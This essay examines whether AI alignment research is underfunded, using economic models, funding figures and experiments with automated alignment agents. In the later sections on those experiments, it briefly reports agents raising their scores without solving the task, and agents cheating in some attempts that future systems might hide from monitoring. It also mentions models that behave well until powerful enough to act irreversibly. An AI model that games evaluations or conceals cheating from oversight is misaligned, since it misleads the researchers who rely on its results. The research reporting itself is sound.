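The spending gap alone does not show that alignment is underfunded, because it doesn't measure what extra money would achieve. Economists who have modeled this mostly find that society should spend far more on reducing AI risk, but they had to assume how well the spending would work.

### The argument and its missing premise

People who treat the Manhattan Project as evidence of underfunding usually reason as follows:

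1. Advanced AI is at least as dangerous as the threat that led the United States to build the bomb.
2. The world spends far less on alignment than the United States spent on the bomb.
3. Therefore the world spends too little on alignment.

The second premise is true on most measures, including peak-year share of GDP, where the gap is nearly 70-fold on the middle estimate. The first is disputed, but many AI researchers take the danger seriously. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

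Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Suppose a town is equally likely to lose its centre to a flood or a gas explosion. A $50 million wall would stop the flood, and $50,000 of valve repairs would prevent the explosion. The town should spend a thousand times as much on the flood, although the two dangers are equally bad. The gas budget is too small only if more repairs would make an explosion less likely, and by enough to justify their cost. Similarly, alignment is underfunded only if more funding would reduce the danger from AI by enough to justify the cost.

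The Manhattan Project's budget is not a standard for how much alignment funding is enough, because nobody chose $2 billion as the right amount to spend against a given level of danger. American leaders feared that Germany would build a bomb first, so they wanted one as soon as possible and paid whatever that took. The project continued even after Allied investigators in Europe had found, by the end of 1944, that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

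The Manhattan Project was expensive mostly because of production costs. If working centrifuges had been available in 1942, the project might have cost much less, though the German threat would have been just as serious. The money also bought a weapon the government wanted for its own use, whereas alignment research is meant only to make another technology safer.

### The belief-consistency letter

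In *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, Lee makes a similar argument to policymakers, comparing about $800 billion a year of US military spending with $0.1 billion for AI safety. Lee argues that anyone who spends 8,000 times less on AI safety than on the military must also believe that the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller.

Lee assumes that the military threat to a country like the United States is no worse than an 8% chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten. The AI budget then implies a very low risk:

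8% ÷ 8,000 = 0.001%

In the forecasts that Lee quotes, the median estimate for an AI catastrophe on that scale was 2.1% among superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments), and 5% to 12% among AI experts. Someone who believes in a 0.001% risk must therefore be almost certain that these groups are wrong. If there were even a 0.05% chance that further study would persuade that person of a 2% risk, this possibility alone would account for the whole 0.001%:

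0.05% × 2% = 0.001%

Lee concludes that policymakers must either spend much more or be 99.95% sure of themselves.

The $0.1 billion is out of date as a measure of all spending. It draws on a 2023 estimate of $0.1 billion to $0.2 billion worldwide and on the $10 million budget of the US AI Safety Institute. With the middle estimate of $2 billion for alignment in 2026, the ratio falls to 400, the implied risk rises to 0.02%, and the policymaker has to be only 99% sure. But most of that $2 billion comes from companies, while a military budget is public money. Lee's ratio is still about right for public money, since the US military budget is 7,000 to 40,000 times what governments and universities worldwide spend on alignment.

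The inference from spending to risk is weaker. One commenter replied that a government could set these budgets simply because it believes military spending does more for its goals. Average spending also doesn't show the marginal return, which is the benefit from the next dollar. Lee addresses this in a footnote by assuming that raising either budget by 10% would reduce the corresponding risk by a similar proportion. For the military, 10% is $80 billion, and for AI safety it is $10 million. On that assumption, if the two risks were equal, a dollar for AI safety would prevent 8,000 times as much harm as a dollar for the military. The argument depends on this assumption, but the letter offers little evidence for it.

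Lee correctly argues in defence that returns would have to differ enormously to justify the present budgets. With an AI risk of 2% and a military risk of 8%, the 8,000-fold gap makes sense only if AI risk responds about 2,000 times less to a given percentage increase in spending. If 10% more military spending reduced military risk by 10%, then 10% more AI safety spending would have to reduce AI risk by just 0.005%. Lee doubts that anyone can be so sure that the money would be wasted. Even a 50% chance that 10% more spending reduces the risk by 10% gives an expected reduction of 5%.

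That is a reasonable argument for adding to a small budget, but a poor one for matching the military's. The first extra $10 million might pay for obviously useful experiments, worth more than anything the last $10 million of an $800 billion budget could buy. When another commenter asked what Lee would buy, Lee suggested better security at AI companies, research grants, teaching, and a reserve to compensate people and businesses if governments had to shut AI down, but gave no prices.

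Budgets also have causes other than beliefs about risk. The *Statement on AI Inconsistency*, a shorter version of the same argument, attributes the 8,000-fold difference to habit. That may well be true, but it weakens the military budget as a benchmark. If the military gets $800 billion out of habit, that figure is not a considered judgement of what military risks deserve, and the mismatch alone does not show which budget is wrong.

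### Jones's model

Jones, an economist at Stanford, calculates how much a country should spend rather than borrowing the figure from another programme. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP and the risk of death was about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones then turns to a model, because he sees little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

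In the model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which arrives at the end of a period of ten years. Spending more lowers the risk but leaves less to consume. They should stop when the last dollar spent on safety is worth no more than a dollar of consumption. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies:

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

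Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. When setting safety rules, US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 times average yearly consumption. If effectiveness is 0.01, which Jones considers cautious, and the risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so the country should spend almost 1.8% of its income.

Effectiveness changes with the amount spent, so the full model describes it with two other numbers. One is the fraction of the risk that any amount of money could remove, which is half in the baseline. The other is how much of that removable risk would disappear if the country spent an entire year's GDP on it, also half in the baseline. Any spending at all is worthwhile only if:

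removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP × number of years × willingness to pay > 1

Willingness to pay is the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of income. Someone aged 40 will have about 30 years left when the danger arrives, worth about 120 years of consumption today. Removing half of a 1% risk to that life is worth 0.6 years of income. The left-hand side is therefore 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so the country should spend something. The exact solution is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. At today's GDP of $33 trillion, that is $5.2 trillion a year. It would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67% for everyone alive.

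| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of it | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 10% of it | 0 | 1.00% |
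| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The rows on effectiveness show how much the best budget depends on the missing premise. When a year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best budget falls by more than half. When it removes 10%, the best budget is zero, because 0.1 × 10 × 0.6 is only 0.6. Under Jones's equations, the budget reaches zero at about 15%. The best budget is also slightly lower when spending is very effective, because the country needs less of it.

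To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values, including an initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The average best budget was 8.1% of GDP. The best budget was at least 1% of GDP, or hundreds of billions of dollars a year, in 65.1% of the runs, and zero in 33.1%. It fell between those levels in fewer than 2% of runs. Present alignment spending is in that range, at about 0.006% of GDP, so a budget like the present one was almost never the best choice in the model.

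Real spending is probably less all-or-nothing than this. In the model, the first dollar is only somewhat more useful than later ones, but a new field may have a few cheap, valuable projects followed by many poor ones. A modest budget could then be right even if a huge one would be wasteful. The proportion of runs in which the best budget is zero also depends on the range of values Jones chose. He treated every level of effectiveness from 0% to 99% as equally likely, and someone who thought alignment research was mostly futile would choose lower values and get far more zeros. No experiment could measure how much of the risk would be removed by spending a year's GDP.

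The model's budget also covers more than alignment, including protection against people who use AI to make biological weapons. It could include the cost of slowing AI down, just as the cost of the Covid response included lockdowns. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) uses the model's result to claim that spending is more than a thousand times too low (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). On 2026 figures, 1% of US GDP is $330 billion, which is 165 times the middle estimate of alignment spending and about 470 times the low one. The gap now reaches a factor of a thousand only with Jones's higher results.

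Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say what the exact number was, only that it "is way bigger than anything we're spending now". His figure of 1% of GDP is more than twice the Manhattan Project's share in its most expensive year. If he is right, a country that matched the wartime budget might still be spending too little.

### The price of removing the risk

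Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate the most that society would pay each year, forever, to eliminate the risk that AI destroys humanity ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of this). That amount is a ceiling on sensible spending rather than a budget. A patient might be willing to pay $100,000 for a cure, but should pay only $100 if that is the price, and nothing if the cure does not work.

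Growiec and Prettner's model begins when an AI that can do all human work takes control of the world's important decisions. Consumption then grows by 5% to 40% a year if the AI's goals match people's, and everyone dies if they don't. In one case, they assume a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance that an AI with good goals at first cannot correct them later and causes extinction after 50 years. They find that society would give up 12% to 98% of its consumption every year to avoid both risks, depending on growth and on how much people care about the future.

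A 1% risk can justify a payment of more than 10% because of the value the model assigns to life. Wellbeing in the model is the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The published results fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 units, where one unit is the level at which life is worth no more than death. The logarithm of 47,000 is 10.8, and in the case with the lowest payment, future growth adds 1.0, for a total of 11.8. Losing 1% of that total is as bad as giving up 11% of consumption every year, and the payment rises to 12% because the risk is delayed.

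The 47,000 appears to be yearly consumption in dollars. If so, the formula rests on the extreme assumption that life becomes worthless only when consumption falls to about a dollar a year. If life lost its value at a fiftieth of present consumption, the same formula would give 5% rather than 12%.

Growiec and Prettner assume that the payment removes all of the risk. If it removed only a tenth, the lowest payment would fall from 12% to a little over 1%.

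Growiec and Prettner also say that even the AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low risk estimates would justify paying at least 10% of consumption. That figure is too high. LeCun puts the chance of catastrophe below 0.01%, and the two 1% risks apply only after an AI takeover. Their own illustration of his view gives only a 0.5% chance that such an AI arrives and takes over. Allowing for that reduces the payment to roughly 0.06% of consumption. In the United States that is still around $15 billion a year, several times worldwide alignment spending, but it assumes that the AI safety programme works perfectly.

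Logarithmic wellbeing is the less cautious of the assumptions they consider. With 3% discounting, 30% growth and the level of risk aversion they think most realistic, their model implies that society should build such an AI only if the immediate risk is below 0.28%. Their preferred version of the model therefore supports stopping AI development at least as strongly as it supports funding alignment.

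### More compute for safety, and earlier

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the allocation of one AI company's compute instead of a country's income. In his baseline, the company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Its AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people lose control of it along the way. A regulator can move compute from customers to safety research, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the value of their services over the period.

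The best plan of this kind concentrates the extra safety work near the beginning, because knowledge gained early protects against every later danger. It reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying capability research. If the probability starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

Gan calls these results a conditional scenario, not an estimate. The 75% probability comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which judged that a strict safety regime could reduce it to 40%. Gan treated that regime as a 12-month pause and set the productivity of safety research to produce the same reduction. The model can therefore show what follows if safety research works that well, but it is not evidence that it does.

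It does include diminishing returns. Half of the safety learning happens without dedicated compute, for example through studying models already in use. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Lower productivity in safety research can also change where its compute should come from. Taking compute from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time but leaves people exposed to each dangerous model for longer. In the baseline, a unit of compute taken from capability research reduces the hazard 25% more than one taken from customers. That advantage disappears if safety research is less than 16.3% as productive as Gan assumes.

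### A third of research budgets

In the 2024 Science paper *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan reports. According to Growiec and Prettner, they estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

Anthropic reportedly used 6% of its research compute for safety, so it would need five to six times as much to reach a third. If the whole industry now spends $1.4 billion a year on safety compute, and this is also 6% of its research compute, a third would be about $8 billion. That would be a large increase for the field but a fortieth of Jones's 1% of GDP. In Gan's model, when the regulator keeps the shares constant, safety gets up to 14.8% of all compute, or 23% of research compute. A third is therefore more than the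 share recommended under the model's baseline budget, though "safety and ethical use" covers more than the safety research in the model.

A fixed share has a practical advantage over a dollar amount because it rises automatically when companies spend more on capability, but it also gives them a reason to relabel ordinary product work as safety. Like the Manhattan Project comparison, it does not by itself show that alignment is underfunded, because the right share depends on what the additional research would achieve.

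### If the risk is small, or companies will deal with it

Some people reject the first premise. According to a 2025 study by Field that Growiec and Prettner cite, experts who give low estimates often see AI as a tool that people can control, while those who give high ones see it as an agent that may escape control. If AI is a controllable tool, alignment is ordinary engineering and doesn't need funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

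In Jones's model, with his other baseline numbers unchanged, the best budget is zero when the risk is below about 0.24%. LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% is far below that. The superforecasters' estimate for human extinction, 0.38%, is above it and would justify spending about 5% of GDP. But their estimate covers the period to 2100, while the model's risk arrives within ten years. If only half of the 0.38% fell in the next decade, the best budget would again be zero. People who agree that the risk is well below 1% can therefore still disagree about whether to spend anything.

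Others may accept that AI can be dangerous but expect companies to fix the problem for commercial reasons. Customers don't want a system that invents facts, ignores instructions or deletes their files, and a company whose model causes serious harm can lose business and face lawsuits. Companies already pay for most alignment research, although no law sets how much they must spend. On this view, alignment spending will rise as AI systems become more valuable, and public money would mostly replace what companies would have spent anyway.

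This argument is strongest for failures that customers notice and companies can correct. It is weaker for a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do something irreversible, because the company would see little warning in its sales. A company could also lose everything it owns in a worldwide catastrophe and still bear only a small part of the harm. For this reason Jones thinks that the level of safety companies choose on their own is almost certainly too low, and he raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

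Competition makes the problem worse. Jones described it to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. A company that slows down cannot stop its rivals, so it may stay in the race and hope to be safer than they are. Companies can therefore have commercial reasons to fund a lot of alignment research and still fund too little. The size of the shortfall depends on what further research could accomplish.

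## Could alignment research make use of far more money?

Alignment research could probably make good use of another billion dollars a year, mainly for compute. It probably could not soon make good use of ten or a hundred times that amount, because experienced researchers are scarce and much of the work has no clear test of success.

A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of extra money it can turn into useful research within a given time. The Manhattan Project could absorb money quickly once its leaders had chosen their processes, because it spent nearly three-quarters of its budget on industrial plant. Thousands of people can build different parts of a factory at once, and most of them don't need to understand nuclear physics. At K-25, once engineers had one working stage, they could use more money to build more of them. Laboratories such as Los Alamos could not grow as easily, because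 the country had a limited number of good physicists.

For alignment, the closest equivalent to a factory is compute. Anthropic's safety researchers may use $1.3 million to $2.6 million of it each per year, and most researchers outside companies have far less. If about 600 of the field's 1,000 technical researchers work outside companies, giving them as much compute as Anthropic's would cost:

600 × $1.3 million to $2.6 million = $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion a year

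This would not require new hires, but some of the 600 would have little use for it, and others would also need access to companies' private models. Funders could also pay for several rival methods at once, as the Manhattan Project did, but each method would need its own researchers.

### Too few people to pay

A 2026 essay on the blog The Counterfactual argues that philanthropists who grow rich from shares in AI companies cannot just put the money into research. Only a few thousand people work on AI risk, so "the absorptive capacity for research funding doesn't exist". The essay proposes spending billions instead on mass media and political campaigns, which can already absorb money on that scale. Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign alone cost $1.1 billion. In 2025 the AI industry spent $105 million on lobbying the federal government, while the CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for AI safety,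 spent $310,000 in total.

The essay suggests hiring senior researchers away from capability teams, where most earn $500,000 to $1 million a year, and buying computing clusters for safety work. A thousand such hires would cost up to $1 billion a year in pay alone. The essay therefore argues more convincingly that research cannot absorb billions immediately than that it never could. It also suggests billion-dollar prizes for solving technical problems, but judges would need a way to tell when someone had solved one.

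Handing out the money takes people too. The Counterfactual estimates that the field has 30 to 60 grantmakers, and that three investigators at Coefficient Giving handled $140 million of technical grants in 2025, or about $47 million each. At that rate, distributing $10 billion a year would take more than 200 investigators. Coefficient's post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* also calls the shortage a key bottleneck, though the post is a job advertisement.

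The Manhattan Project came up in an earlier version of this dispute, when Buck Shlegeris, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took questions online in 2019. Someone asked what aligning an advanced AI would cost in total, and mentioned that only about 3.7% of the Manhattan Project's money had gone on research and development. Another participant replied that progress on alignment at that point depended entirely on getting good people to do conceptual work, and that a lot of money would be needed later. Shlegeris thought that experienced researchers would usually do more good through their own work than by helping amateurs with theirs. If that is still true, a sudden influx of newcomers could slow down the researchers best able to train them.

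### Megaprojects and a million researchers

Supporters of much larger projects think the field should train and recruit the people it lacks. One online discussion of alignment "megaprojects" included proposals for a network of universities devoted to the subject and an indefinite basic income for anyone who worked only on alignment. A participant hoped for a million technical researchers, at a cost of more than $100 billion a year. He argued that even inefficient fields such as medicine make faster progress when more people join them.

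A hundred billion dollars is about 0.3% of US GDP, less than the Manhattan Project's peak share. But spread over a million researchers, it comes to only $100,000 each, including compute. At $300,000 each, a million researchers would cost $300 billion, and at the present average of about $2 million, they would cost $2 trillion. Training them would also take time. The number of technical researchers has been growing by about 21% a year, and at that rate it would take 36 years to grow from 1,000 to a million.

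Other participants asked how a funder offering an unconditional income would tell researchers from people who just wanted the money. One preferred expanding existing programmes, such as British centres for training doctoral students in AI, because universities already have teachers and buildings. Another worry was that some people who train for alignment end up in capability jobs, so a training budget could partly benefit capability work.

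The same discussion contained evidence that money was short at the time. After FTX collapsed, some grants arrived so late that researchers who had funding lent money to those still waiting. Faster and longer grants would have helped those people even if the field could not have absorbed billions.

### More applicants than places

The first round of the UK-led Alignment Project attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute invited 101 full proposals and funded 60 projects, or about one in 13 applications.

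Funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals at the winners' average of £450,000 each would have cost another £18 million, or about $25 million. Funding all 800 applications would have cost about £360 million, or $480 million, but many may not have been worth supporting. The round is therefore good evidence that alignment research could have used tens of millions of dollars more, but weak evidence that it could have used billions.

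Grants can also attract people from other fields. One funded team includes the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI. Stanford researchers Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working to make the results of AI training more predictable. Hiring established academics adds experienced people much faster than training students does.

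Fellowships for new researchers are even more selective. By one unpublished count, many accept fewer than 3% of applicants, though 2,000 to 2,500 people should complete one in 2026. That is at least twice the estimated number of full-time technical researchers, so the field may need jobs and supervisors more than it needs beginners. Low acceptance rates exaggerate the number of people turned away, because the same person can apply to several programmes. Many fellowships also take fewer people than they have room for, which suggests most rejected applicants do not meet their standards.

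### Paying AI agents to do the research

AI agents could get around the shortage of people, because a funder can run more of them by buying more compute. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment with nine agents, each a copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. The weak model stands in for people, who may have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

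A method's score was the share of a performance gap that it recovered. Suppose the weak teacher answers 60% of questions correctly, and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on the correct answers. If the strong model reaches 75% after learning from the weak teacher, the method has recovered 15 of the 20 points, for a score of 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a common forum, using a combined 800 hours or so and $18,000 of compute and model access. At $300,000 a year each, the two researchers would have cost about $11,500 for their week, so the agents were not obviously cheaper, but they made much more progress for the money.

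The result carried over unevenly to other settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's training systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They had tested only one idea in a simple way, so a better attempt might succeed. The agents also sometimes found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

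A billion dollars would pay for about 55,000 experiments of this size, but it would be hard to find enough alignment problems that a computer can score. Anthropic chose the problem in this experiment because it was "unusually well-suited to automation", with a single objective measure of success. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck is now moving from coming up with ideas and testing them to designing evaluations on which agents can improve their scores without exploiting flaws in the evaluations. Spending more on agents would therefore increase the need for people who can design good tests.

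### Ten measurable failures

That August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The ten alignment failures they studied included deception, jailbreaks, leaking private information and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users even when they are wrong. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents devised ways to retrain small, freely available models, and each attempt had about half an hour on one chip.

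The agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five public tests for each failure. For each test, the study measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that rises from 40% to 70% has closed half of the gap to 100%. The study then combined the test results with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. Closing 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another gives 30%, where an ordinary average would give 50%. The study also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

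The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Their best methods also helped on an unseen test, in most simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety were paid to propose methods, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human proposal on each of the seven failures that people worked on. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%. These averages overstate the difference between the best ideas, because the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

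The human researchers also had to submit their ideas without testing and improving them. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of their lead was probably luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the results as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. The model for each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips for its experiments, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

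The researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best method had closed 65% of the gap on a simulated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This result is more useful for judging whether extra money could help with the strongest models, but it covers only the ten failures in the study. The researchers did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. Their monitoring caught agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, and future agents may hide it better.

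### Work without a clear score

Many important alignment questions have no test like these. For example, a developer might need to decide whether a model that behaves well in experiments will still behave well once it has much more power. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls such tasks "fuzzy". Reasonable experts can disagree about the answer, and for some of these tasks human judgement is systematically wrong. In capability research, by contrast, developers can usually measure a new model's performance and try again.

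Training agents on human approval can make the problem worse, because it teaches them to produce work that reviewers accept. The remaining mistakes will tend to be ones reviewers miss. Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistakes, so a large body of research can contain less independent evidence than it seems to.

Suppose ten studies find that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same assumption, such as that the model cannot tell when it is being tested, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is 10%. Paying agents to do a thousand more studies with the same assumption would not reduce that chance.

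In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes like this, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that a developer who wrongly concludes that a very capable AI is safe may release it before anyone finds the error. They see two main ways to prepare agents for fuzzy work. One is to train them on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over, and the other is to break hard tasks into parts that people can check. Neither is ready for this use. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because better methods for it might help agents learn to judge fuzzier work.

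Agents have also done poorly on open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the original authors to review the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model access and additional money for chips. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

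A larger budget would probably not have improved either agent's project. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats to their findings.

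Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. Another run with an OpenAI model had similar problems. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, which may well do better.

### What the recent growth has bought

Philanthropic funding for AI safety will more than triple between 2025 and 2026 if funders meet their forecasts. The most direct evidence on how well the field is using the extra money comes from Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving quoted by The Counterfactual, who wrote that his team had roughly tripled both its staff and its grants in a year with about the same impact per dollar. If he is right, the field was not yet close to the limit of what it could use well. But he was judging his own team's choices, and many of the grants were probably too recent to have produced much research.

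New money has created and expanded organisations. Coefficient's grants to Resolution and Redwood Research are each large enough to pay for many hires. The effect on the total number of researchers is less clear. Coefficient's technical grants grew 3.4-fold in 2025, while the number of technical researchers had been rising by only about 21% a year. Multi-year grants, bigger compute budgets or higher pay could explain the difference.

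Higher pay can increase spending without adding any research. Giving 600 independent researchers a raise of $200,000 each would cost $120 million a year and add no research if they would all have stayed anyway. If the raise attracted capability researchers or stopped people from leaving for companies, it could be a good use of money. The salaries that companies advertise are not enough to determine which would happen, because they do not show how pay at independent groups has changed.

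It is too early to judge most of the resulting research, because Coefficient made some of its largest commitments only in the summer of 2026.

An online forecast, *AI safety philanthropic capital*, projects that the money available to the field will grow much faster than the field's ability to spend it responsibly. In its model, spending is $0.22 billion in 2025. By 2028, available funding is 31 times that amount, at $6.84 billion a year, while responsible spending is 4.2 times that amount, at $0.92 billion. About $20 billion builds up unspent before the field can absorb the full yearly amount in 2033.

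Catching up by 2033 requires capacity to grow by about 49% a year after 2028. If it grew by only 21% a year, as the number of researchers has, the field would not catch up until the late 2030s unless spending per researcher also rose.

Funders' commitments are expected to grow 3.3-fold from 2025 to 2026, much faster than the model's recommended limit of 4.2-fold over three years. Commitments run ahead of spending, so the difference is smaller than it looks. Still, either the limit is too low or funders are already committing money faster than the field can use it well.
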